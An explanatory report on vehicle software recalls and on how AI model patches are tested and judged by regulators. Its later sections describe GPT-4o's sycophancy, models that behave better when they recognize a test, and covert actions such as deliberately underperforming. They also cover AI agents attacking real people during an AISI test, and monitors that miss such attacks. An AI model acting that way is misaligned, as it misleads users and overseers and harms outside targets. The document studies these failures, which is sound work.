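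If Cummings is right, even much better warnings would have limited value, because a camera can check where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road. Keeping Autopilot off roads with cross traffic would remove some of the danger without depending on the driver's attention, and safety engineers would rank it above a warning. Drivers would lose a function they had paid for, which helps explain why a carmaker would try warnings first.

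NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query.

### Waymo: taxis that tried to get out of the bus's way

A Waymo taxi has no driver to warn, so the company has to correct how the car drives. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes that all 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some set off again while children were still getting on or off the bus.

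Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software has functions that keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These functions had caused no such trouble until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the way.

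The rule about not blocking buses had not changed, but it now received different predictions. A change-impact analysis should look for this kind of side effect.

Waymo sent the release to most of its cars in mid-September. The first event it later linked to the defect came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. News media reported that on the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped at a side street and then drove around the front of a bus and along its whole left side, near students who were getting off.

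NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17 because of the Atlanta report. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month. On October 30 a company safety committee decided to release a hotfix rather than wait for the next regular update, and Waymo installed it in stages from November 5 to 17. In the new software, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over keeping out of the way. On December 2 another company board, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, decided to conduct a recall. Waymo, which knew of no collisions, filed it on December 10.

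### What happened after the hotfix

By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). A district representative said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that Waymo refused to stop operating. The district also sent the company a video dated December 1, two weeks after the hotfix reached every car. It showed a Waymo passing a bus that had been flashing its red lights for almost a minute while students boarded.

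Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the updates had brought performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers". This may have been true, since many people drive badly around school buses, but it did not mean the violations had stopped.

A mismatch in the counts was an early sign that the hotfix might not address every cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from September 25 to November 14, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. Either several of those violations brought no citation, or Waymo did not attribute them to the behavior it had corrected.

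An incident on January 12, 2026 had a different immediate cause. A Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent a remote assistant, an employee or contractor who advises the cars from a distance, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five vehicles driven by people also passed the bus. Two days later the district reported another violation, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

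The software had apparently stopped and waited, as the hotfix was meant to make it do. It then acted on a wrong answer from a person. On December 3, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the criteria by which a car or a remote assistant decides that the car may pass a stopped school bus.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as noting that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The query will look for the causes of these later violations. NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation at about the same time.

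Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but citations are a poor measure of how the cars behave. The first event that Waymo linked to the defect brought no citation, and the company knew about it only from its own monitoring. Schools also close for much of the summer, so the cars met fewer school buses from March to November than they would in eight months of classes. A better measure would be the number of violations per 10,000 encounters with a stopped school bus. Waymo has the data to calculate this, and NHTSA had asked how often each vehicle had such encounters.

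### Why the recall and the query cover different numbers of vehicles

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, the number of fifth-generation driving systems that could operate without a driver and ran the faulty software between August 20 and November 5, 2025. The query covers 2,895, a figure that dates from a year later.

The 2,895 vehicles in the query cannot be all of Waymo's fifth-generation cars, because the company recalled 3,871 such systems in June 2026 over their behavior in construction zones, according to NHTSA. EcoloAuto reported that the query covers almost three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, which implies a fleet of about 3,900. The most likely explanation is that NHTSA is counting the cars from the 2025 recall that are still in the fleet. About 170 of them would have left service since, and the query would exclude the cars Waymo added later.

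### Ford: software that detected leaks from cracked injectors

Of the three queries, only Ford's has produced a different remedy. The 1.5-liter engine in some Escape and Bronco Sport SUVs has high-pressure fuel injectors that can crack under stress. Ford told NHTSA that a cracked injector can leak 19 liters of fuel an hour into the cylinder head, and the fuel can then run out through a drain hole directly above the hot exhaust and turbocharger.

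Ford recalled 521,746 vehicles in November 2022 and another 42,652 in March 2024. Both times it left the injectors in place and had dealers install new engine software. When the software detects a drop in fuel pressure, it shuts off the high-pressure pump, limits the engine's power so that the hot surfaces cool, and displays a message to seek service. Ford (2024) explained that a low-pressure pump keeps running so that the car can still move. Dealers also fitted a tube that carries leaked fuel past the hot parts and onto the road.

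NHTSA objected that this did not address the root cause, because nobody would replace an injector until it had cracked. It was also concerned about the tube and asked, among other things, whether Ford knew of any earlier remedy, by any carmaker, that involved knowingly leaking fuel onto the road.

Ford (2024) defended the remedy with counts of engine fires in which it could not rule out a cracked injector:

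| Recall | Fires before the repair | Fires after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 81 among 521,746 vehicles | 11 among 440,293 vehicles |
| March 2024 | 8 among 42,652 vehicles | 0 among 30,268 vehicles |

In the larger group, the share of vehicles that caught fire fell by 84 percent. But this comparison doesn't account for how long each vehicle was on the road. Ford built the oldest vehicles in 2018, so some had run for four years without the software, while no repaired vehicle had been driven with it for two. If the average vehicle had spent three times as long without the software as with it, the fire rate per year on the road would have fallen by about 52 percent.

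The absence of fires in the smaller group, the repaired vehicles, is also weak evidence, because Ford had begun writing to their owners only six months earlier. Suppose the repaired vehicles had been on the road for a quarter as long as the unrepaired ones. Even if the software had no effect, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of no fires among them.

Ford could not inspect the injectors in most of the 11 vehicles that burned after the repair. It found a cracked injector in one that it bought back. A dealer's customers had smelled fuel while test-driving that vehicle, and they saw flames under the hood after they parked and got out. The driver of another reported that it would not accelerate above 15 mph, which Ford took as a sign that the software had detected a crack and limited the damage. Photos of that car still showed minor burns in the engine compartment.

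Ford also pointed out that NHTSA had accepted detection software as a remedy before. In February 2024 the agency closed another investigation of engine fires after the manufacturer issued software to detect an impending failure, warn the driver and limit power. NHTSA had found lower fire rates in most of the repaired models. Ford's argument was fair, since the case suggests that detection software can sometimes be enough. However, Ford's software reacts to a loss of fuel pressure, by which time the injector is already leaking, whereas Medtronic's heart-lead alert usually gave patients several days' warning before a harmful shock.

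In March 2025 Ford discovered that the software was not correctly installed on about 33,576 vehicles that its records and the completion reports had counted as repaired. The owners had believed their cars were protected, but Ford had to recall them again.

On May 29, 2025, NHTSA gave Ford a full technical briefing on its concerns. On June 10, Ford presented evidence that the remedy prevented fires, and they discussed whether it addressed the combined risk of fires and spilled fuel. Ford agreed to a new remedy that month and filed a recall on July 11. The recall covers 694,271 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V467* (2025). About 130,000 of these were not in the 2022 or 2024 recalls because Ford had built them with the detection software already installed.

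Dealers are to install injectors of a different design, replace the fuel rail that feeds them, and update the software again. Owners who lack the detection software can get it as an interim remedy until the parts are ready. Ford planned to send letters about the final remedy in the last week of July 2026, 44 months after its first recall.

NHTSA closed the query on October 30, 2025. The agency's summary, *Underhood fires caused by fuel leak* (2025), notes that the original remedy did not repair or replace the defective part and may have introduced new safety defects, such as fuel spilling near the spark plugs and onto public roads.

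By then Ford had confirmed cracked injectors in eight vehicles that had burned, six of which lacked the software. It knew of no injuries. The software probably prevented some fires, and it was a sensible interim measure while Ford developed new parts, but it was much harder to justify as a permanent remedy. Ford estimated that only 0.3 percent of the vehicles, or about 2,100, had the defect, so most of the new injectors will replace ones that might never have cracked. Replacing them is expensive but, as with the Bolt's batteries, does not endanger the owners.

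### What each remedy took for granted

Each company's remedy depended on an assumption that it could have tested more thoroughly before it relied on the new software:

| Company | Assumption behind the remedy | A test that could have challenged it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Drivers would notice the added warnings and pay attention | Compare how attentive drivers are with the old and the new warnings |
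| Waymo | Correcting one decision would keep the cars from passing school buses | Stage many kinds of bus stop, with remote assistants who sometimes answer wrongly |
| Ford | A car with a cracked injector is safe enough once the software detects the leak | Run engines with cracked injectors and measure both the heat and the fuel spilled |

Tesla made an assumption about how people behave that it could have tested with a few hundred ordinary drivers. NHTSA's questions about human behavior suggest that the agency doubted Tesla had done so. Ford made an assumption about a physical process that engineers can reproduce on a test bench, and it eventually measured how fast returned injectors leaked. The results supported part of Ford's case about fires but could not resolve the objection to leaving a cracking part in the car.

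Waymo's problem is harder because no single line of code determines when the car passes a school bus. Developers train prediction software of this kind largely on recorded driving. The hotfix changed which of two goals takes priority, so it could not help if the car failed to recognize the bus's signals or received bad advice. NHTSA has not yet established why the later violations happened, but the January event suggests that a car can pass a school bus for more than one reason and that Waymo had corrected only one.

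The company could have prevented most of the violations in Austin, without knowing every cause, by keeping its cars off the streets while children were traveling to and from school. That would also have made the taxis unavailable for about eight hours a day. Routing the cars away from bus stops at those times might have been a reasonable compromise.

### Do recall rules suit continuously updated driving software?

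When the regulator opened the query, Waymo said it favored further discussion of recall procedures for driving software that companies can update over time, EcoloAuto reported. The present rules are an awkward fit for such software because they are designed for recalls in which a maker has to find the owners and persuade them to visit a dealer. Waymo owned every car in its school-bus recall and had finished updating them 23 days before it filed, so it had no outside owners to notify or updates left to install.

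Investigations are also much slower than software development. Almost a year passed between Waymo's hotfix and NHTSA's query, and the cars will have received other updates in that time. Tesla made a related argument when regulators investigated its Full Self-Driving system in poor visibility. It told them that later updates would have prevented three of the nine crashes under review, according to WTOP News' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). If so, a finding about the old software would partly describe a danger that no longer exists. But the claim doesn't cover the other six crashes, and a regulator would need Tesla's data and probably its simulations to check the first three.

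A broad duty to recall could also discourage improvements. If every safety update counted as a recall, a company might hold back small corrections to avoid the publicity. Koopman, by contrast, warned in 2024 that unless NHTSA responded forcefully to Tesla, other carmakers would start sending out inadequate remedies too.

The best reason to keep the recall rules is that they create a public record. Waymo's filing describes the defect and its cause, and gives the date by which every car had the remedy. Without that date, nobody outside the company could have known that most of the violations came after the remedy was installed. Tesla's later Autopilot updates, which aimed to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes, were not part of the recall and left no comparable record.

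It is unclear whether Waymo would have filed a recall without pressure. Before it did, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed to ask whether a software fix existed and whether Waymo planned to file a recall for it.

Two recalls in 2026 show that the rules can handle a fleet whose software keeps changing. In the first, Waymo's cars could slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. Before it had a final remedy, Waymo restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps. NHTSA required it to describe the eventual remedy in an amended report. In the second, cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, and Waymo first restricted freeway driving. According to NHTSA, it began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to the freeways on June 25. In both cases Waymo limited what the cars could do while it worked on the software, which it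 had declined to do in Austin.

The rules would work better if they required different evidence. Letters to owners serve no purpose when the company owns the whole fleet, and NHTSA could drop them. It could instead require the company to choose a measure of the hazard when it files, such as violations per 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses, and report it after every later release. The FDA already asks for something similar when a device maker commits to a pass mark in a change control plan. If Waymo had been reporting such a rate since December 2025, NHTSA could have seen within weeks whether the hotfix was working, instead of opening a query 11 months later.

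## What a patch changes in an AI model, and how it is tested

Waymo could trace the school-bus violations it corrected back to one software release. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, can rarely locate a fault so precisely. A language model writes text by repeatedly calculating which word or word fragment should come next, using billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the output improves. No single weight holds a rule such as "do not flatter the user", so a developer cannot fix the behavior by finding a faulty line of code and rewriting it.

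### Five ways to correct a model after release

Suppose a chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses of a medicine. Its developer has five main kinds of AI patch to choose from:

| Patch | What the developer changes | What stays in the model | Typical time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The weights, by training on better answers | Most earlier learning, perhaps including some of the dangerous tendency | Days to months |
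| New instructions | The standing text that the model receives before each conversation | All the weights | Minutes to hours |
| Filter | A separate program that blocks certain requests or answers | All the weights | Hours if a suitable filter exists, otherwise weeks |
| Restricted access | Who can use the model, or which functions it has | All the weights | Minutes to hours |
| Rollback | The version of the model in service | Any flaws of the earlier version | About a day in the case of GPT-4o |

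If a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, developers can add instructions, filters or access restrictions, but the model would still recommend that dose without them, much as an aircraft's airframe stays the same when stability augmentation software is added. Retraining can remove the tendency, but it may work only for requests that resemble the training examples. A user who asks about the same medicine in another language, or within a story, may still get the old answer.

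Instructions are quick to change because the developer only edits text. However, the model's response also depends on everything else in the conversation, so a long or persistent conversation can override them. They also work only in the product that contains them. Suppose a coding agent often fails to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, and its developer adds an instruction to report them. A business that runs the same model in other software without that instruction would not get the benefit.

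A safety filter can fail by missing a dangerous answer or by blocking a legitimate question, such as one from a nurse. Restricting access reduces the number of people exposed but does not change the model. Anthropic has used both methods. It built safety filters into Fable 5, its generally available model, and offers the related Mythos 5 without them, by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

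None of the five patches reaches copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI used two of these patches within two days. It had just updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

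The problem came from how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer's reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A change-impact analysis that examined each change separately could easily have missed this combined effect.

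OpenAI's tests also missed the sycophancy. The update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But people often like being agreed with, so that trial had much the same weakness as the thumbs-up signal. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive results.

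OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid introducing new faults. In regulators' terms, changing the instructions was the interim action and the rollback was the final one.

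The rollback removed what the update had introduced, but the earlier version may still have been sycophantic. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time before the update. The company therefore also planned to refine its training, add a sycophancy test to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

### Why retraining is hard to confine

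A model uses largely the same weights to answer questions about medicine, law and cooking. Training that adjusts those weights to improve one answer can also change others. The model may also learn a different rule from the one the developer intended, because several rules can fit the same examples.

In *Where Did the Update Go*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained models to follow a made-up office rule that files science and technology news under business. After training, one of them, the 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, refiled 83 percent of such articles. But it also changed 21.8 percent of its answers to questions unrelated to classifying news, and its accuracy on those questions fell by 10.5 percentage points.

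In the training examples, business was always option C and science was always option D. The model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. More than 80 percent of the answers that changed on unrelated questions moved to C. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, the share of answers that changed on unrelated questions fell to 7.9 percent and the accuracy loss disappeared. A developer who tested only news articles would have considered the first version a success.

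Another update trained the model on 400 false facts, as a developer might do to test whether it can change what a model treats as true. The model had rated every training answer as wrong, so it learned to avoid the answer it rated best on almost every question. Its accuracy on other questions fell to 7.6 percent, well below the 28.6 percent expected from guessing.

### Auditing an update against a declared region

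Usama and Qadir propose that developers state beforehand where an update is supposed to act, and then check whether it acted anywhere else. They call the permitted region a declared change envelope. The audit has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer defines the region, for example "medical questions", and publishes a hash of the definition. A hash is a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change to the wording.
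2. The developer trains the new version.
3. Both versions answer the same sample of users' questions, though users still see only the old version's answers.
4. The auditor counts how often the two versions choose different answers to questions outside the region. That share is the leakage.

Setting the region first prevents a developer from drawing it around whatever changed and reporting no leakage. The developer must also report what share of traffic the region covers, since a region that includes every question would be meaningless.

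The audit checks only whether the old and new versions give the same answers. It needs no labels (known correct answers), so nobody has to mark thousands of answers, but it also counts an improvement outside the region as leakage.

The researchers tested the method on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from 11 domains. They made 256 variants of six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The techniques they used included training a small add-on to the weights (LoRA), retraining every weight, training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), reinforcement learning, and editing individual facts directly.

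The Qwen model answered 2,000 medical exam questions before and after the medical update. The update changed 22.1 percent of its answers inside the target region, but also 9.9 percent of those outside it. Rerunning the unchanged model with the questions grouped differently changed only 0.7 percent of answers, because of tiny rounding differences. The update therefore changed answers outside the region at about 14 times the background rate.

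Law was among the subjects outside the region. Usama and Qadir describe the danger as a medical update that silently rewrites a tenth of a model's legal answers. The 9.9 percent they measured is an average over all non-medical questions, so the figure for law alone may be somewhat higher or lower.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this. The figures imply that, for every 10,000 non-medical questions, about 440 answers changed from wrong to right, 330 from right to wrong, and 220 from one wrong answer to another. The developer would see only a 1.1-point rise in accuracy, but a lawyer who had relied on one of the 330 answers would now get a wrong one.

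### How many questions the audit needs

If an audit finds no changed answers, about 150 questions are enough under the rule of three to show with 95 percent confidence that leakage is below 2 percent. Usama and Qadir's main method needs 451. Most of the extra questions are needed because the method assumes nothing about the leakage rate beforehand, which lets one audit support whatever limit the results justify. If the auditor fixes the 2 percent limit in advance, a second method needs only 172. With either method, the auditor can check the results at any time and stop as soon as they are good enough, without raising the risk of a false pass above 5 percent.

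In a simulation without this protection, an auditor recalculated an ordinary 95 percent bound after every five questions and stopped at the first pass. The auditor wrongly passed 33 percent of updates whose true leakage was exactly at the limit. A carmaker that restarts a trial after each incident likewise gives itself unfair extra chances to pass.

No ordinary LoRA update on the two main models passed even a 5 percent limit. Training more gently, or mixing in the old model's answers to earlier questions, either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. What worked was anchoring, in which training also penalizes the new version for departing from the old version's answers to a set of unlabeled questions in the same format. The Qwen results show the difference:

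| Training method | Medical leakage | With anchoring | News-rule leakage | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small add-on (LoRA) | 9.9% | 1.4% | 21.8% | 1.1% |
| All weights, smallest training steps | 6.1% | 1.7% | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| Pairs of answers (DPO) | 9.0% | 2.7% | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 2.2% | 19.7% | 1.5% |

The anchored LoRA versions of the medical, legal and news updates met the 5 percent limit on both Qwen and Llama after 200 to 1,750 questions. After new training runs, they met it again on held-out questions. Anchoring preserved the large change in the news rule, but on Qwen it lost part of the small gain in medical accuracy. Anchoring did not work reliably on Mistral.

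An update can have low average leakage and still badly damage one subject. One anchored update that taught false facts had overall leakage of 5.3 percent, yet it changed about 90 percent of answers to questions closely related to those facts. The researchers recommend auditing important subjects separately, which for a safety patch would include the refusals that earlier patches put in place. The medical update changed 1.4 to 2.1 percent of refusals on 720 unsafe requests, against a background level of 0.3 to 1.0 percent, which is fairly reassuring for that one update.

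The method's biggest limitation is that it does not yet work for open-ended chat. Another model judged that regrouping the questions alone changed the substance of 21 percent of Qwen's long answers and 11 percent of Llama's. With that much variation, no update could pass a 5 or 10 percent limit. The audit therefore suits a model that sorts insurance claims much better than the chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose.

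The changes from repeated patches also add up. After four ordinary updates in a row, the Qwen model had changed 19 percent of its answers on matters outside all four declared regions. With anchoring, the figure was 4.3 percent. With a limit of 5 percent per update, the guaranteed maximum for total change reaches 100 percent after about 20 updates, so it no longer rules anything out.

### A guarantee made before the update

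In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues calculate how much a model's weights can change before the model might break a requirement, then keep every update within those limits.

A model with a single weight, w, might flag a message as threatening if w times the message's threat score is above 1. If every threatening message in the test set scores at least 0.6 and every harmless one at most 0.4, any w from 1.7 to 2.5 sorts them all correctly. If later training on other messages moves w to 2.8, the method pulls it back to 2.5, the nearest permitted value, regardless of what the new training data were or who chose them.

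A real model has a range for each weight, and together these ranges form a box with one dimension per weight. An algorithm enlarges the box while checking that even the worst combination of weights inside it still meets the requirement. A larger box gives the model more room to learn something new.

The guarantee concerns average performance on the old task, measured from a sample, so it needs a safety margin. If the requirement is an error rate of at most δ, N is the number of test examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong, the worst measured error rate in the box must be no higher than

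δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

For an error rate limit of 10 percent, 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 3.9 points, so the measured rate must be no higher than 6.1 percent. With 10,000 examples, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

All of this assumes that the starting model already meets the requirement and that the test examples are a random sample of the cases the model will face. The method does not guarantee anything about performance on the new task, so an update that changes nothing would still meet the requirement.

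It also protects only what the developer has specified. In the experiments the requirement was accuracy, so the medical update that changed 9.9 percent of unrelated answers while slightly raising accuracy could have passed. A developer who anticipated this problem could require stable answers instead.

The bigger difficulty is that the worst-case calculation overestimates the danger more as a network gets deeper and wider. In a deep network, it may leave the early layers almost no room to change. In their tests with language models, the researchers avoided this by leaving the model itself unchanged and training and protecting only a simple final layer, which sorted the model's output into categories such as hateful or not hateful. This layer kept useful guarantees when they retrained it on new kinds of hate speech and on reviews in other languages. The result is useful for content moderation,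 but it falls far short of a guarantee for retraining a whole chatbot.

### When a model recognizes the test

Unlike the Lexus GX 460, which slid the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, a language model may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test, such as an implausible company name or a conveniently placed password. This evaluation awareness can make a patch look better than it is.

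Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of cases when it recognizes that it is being tested and in 10 percent otherwise. Before a patch, it recognizes 20 percent of tests, so the measured violation rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 percent. If the patch's only effect is to raise that share to 80 percent, the measured rate falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percent. The developer would report that violations had fallen by about two-thirds, while users would see no change.

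The opposite bias is also possible, because a model may act more recklessly when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. In four incidents Anthropic examined, its model Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

More realistic tests help keep models from recognizing that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulations of a coding assistant working inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that the models could not reliably tell records of these tests from records of real use. But Anthropic has cautioned that simulated deployments never perfectly replicate real ones, and that its own checks are far from enough to rule out subtler forms of test awareness.

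In other tests, AISI started models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about the results, partly because models were becoming more aware of evaluations.

### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how they wrote a short set of principles against such conduct and trained two OpenAI models to reason about those principles before acting.

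Researchers then tested the models o3 and o4-mini in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training. Covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, but a few serious failures remained.

After training, however, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers therefore varied this awareness, and found that the models acted covertly less often when they recognized a test in their reasoning than when they did not. They concluded that awareness might explain part of the improvement.

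Test recognition probably does not explain all of the drop in o3's rate of covert action from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Even if the model never acted covertly when it recognized a test, and otherwise behaved as before, it would have had to recognize about 97 percent of the tests to produce that drop. The true improvement is probably large, but 0.4 percent is not a safe estimate of how often the trained model would act covertly in ordinary use.

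### The UK institute's replay

AISI had to judge a model's conduct after a real incident. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking skills, according to its *Incident Report*. Some of the AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations outside the test. Axios counted 19 such actions in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters.

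Testing a model with its filters off is reasonable, like testing an aircraft with its augmentation system off, but it requires a secure environment, and the open internet is not secure.

In October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious actions, had behaved this way. Its researchers gave the model a summary of its actions up to a certain point, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The edits did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. In its reasoning, it often mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse.

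In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Replays alone cannot establish that the other three models were safer, even though their rates were lower. According to The Indian Express, AISI acknowledged that models might act differently if they have information that they are in a simulation or a test. A model may therefore behave better only because it detects signs of a test.

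A model that thinks its target is fake may use that as an excuse to attack, as Mythos 5 did, while a model that thinks evaluators are watching for an attack may refrain. Researchers could begin to separate these effects by comparing attack rates between runs where a model mentioned a test and runs where it didn't. Adding and removing the clues that point to a test would give better evidence, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. AISI warned that written reasoning is not enough to establish what drove a model's actions.

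Developers cannot assume that a newer model will be safer. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

The replay also exposed a weakness in filters that rely on a model's reasoning. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made the attack look harmless. A developer who offers such a monitor as a patch should test it on cases where the reasoning is wrong and the action is dangerous.

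## What AI laws require of a fix, and what regulators have accepted

AISI could replay Mythos 5's attack because it had run the original test and kept the records. A regulator that tells a company to repair a chatbot usually has less evidence, often only the company's description of what it changed. Several authorities have had to decide whether such a description was enough to let a restricted AI service return.

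### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, which made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data on such a scale, did not check users' ages, and gave out inaccurate information about people (Paganini, 2023, *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands*).

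Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the conditions for lifting the order. By April 30 OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, state a lawful basis for training on it, and let people object. It also had to let people correct false information about themselves, or erase it if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI had to start asking users their age as soon as the service returned, but had until September 30 to introduce a system that verified the answer.

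OpenAI replied with a letter describing its changes and restored access on April 28. It had published the notice, added an online opt-out form and begun asking new users for their date of birth. It offered to erase inaccurate information but said it could not yet correct such information.

Anyone could confirm most of these changes by opening the website, but they couldn't confirm that the age question worked, because a child can type in a false date of birth. The later deadline for real age verification suggests the Garante regarded the question as an interim measure.

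The Garante lifted the order without settling whether ChatGPT was lawful. It continued its inquiry and later fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reported that a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point. Later regulators can therefore learn little from the case about whether OpenAI's changes were adequate.

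### Grok in Southeast Asia, 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around December 29, 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit images posted there, and many used it to undress people in photographs. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) includes that estimate and lists the companies' corrections. By their account, they strengthened the filters against sexual images of minors on January 4, limited image generation to paying users around January 9, and had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes by January 20.

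X had also said it would "geoblock" such images where they are illegal, according to Black Belt News Network. A geoblock applies only in certain places, so a regulator in one country can learn little from a test in another.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok in January. According to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, they presented the blocks as corrective and said they would restore access once xAI and X had demonstrated legal compliance and stronger safeguards. In practice, all three accepted quite modest demonstrations.

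Malaysia blocked Grok on January 11 and lifted the block on January 23, two days after officials met representatives of X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reported that the regulator relied on the company's "initial confirmation" that it had put the required measures in place. The regulator promised continuous monitoring.

The Philippines lifted its ban on Grok after five days. xAI had told the country's cybercrime agency that Grok would no longer use "any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). An agency official said, "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied." But the announcement included no test results and described the problem as resolved "based on information provided by xAI", as reported in Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban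 on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). It is unclear when officials made their technical assessment. Newsbytes.PH places it before the ban was lifted, while Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) places it before the ban was imposed.

Indonesia initially found that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against its use to turn photographs into pornographic images. It began restoring access around February 1, after X sent a letter promising technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents. An official called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. The ministry said it would keep verifying the measures and could block Grok again.

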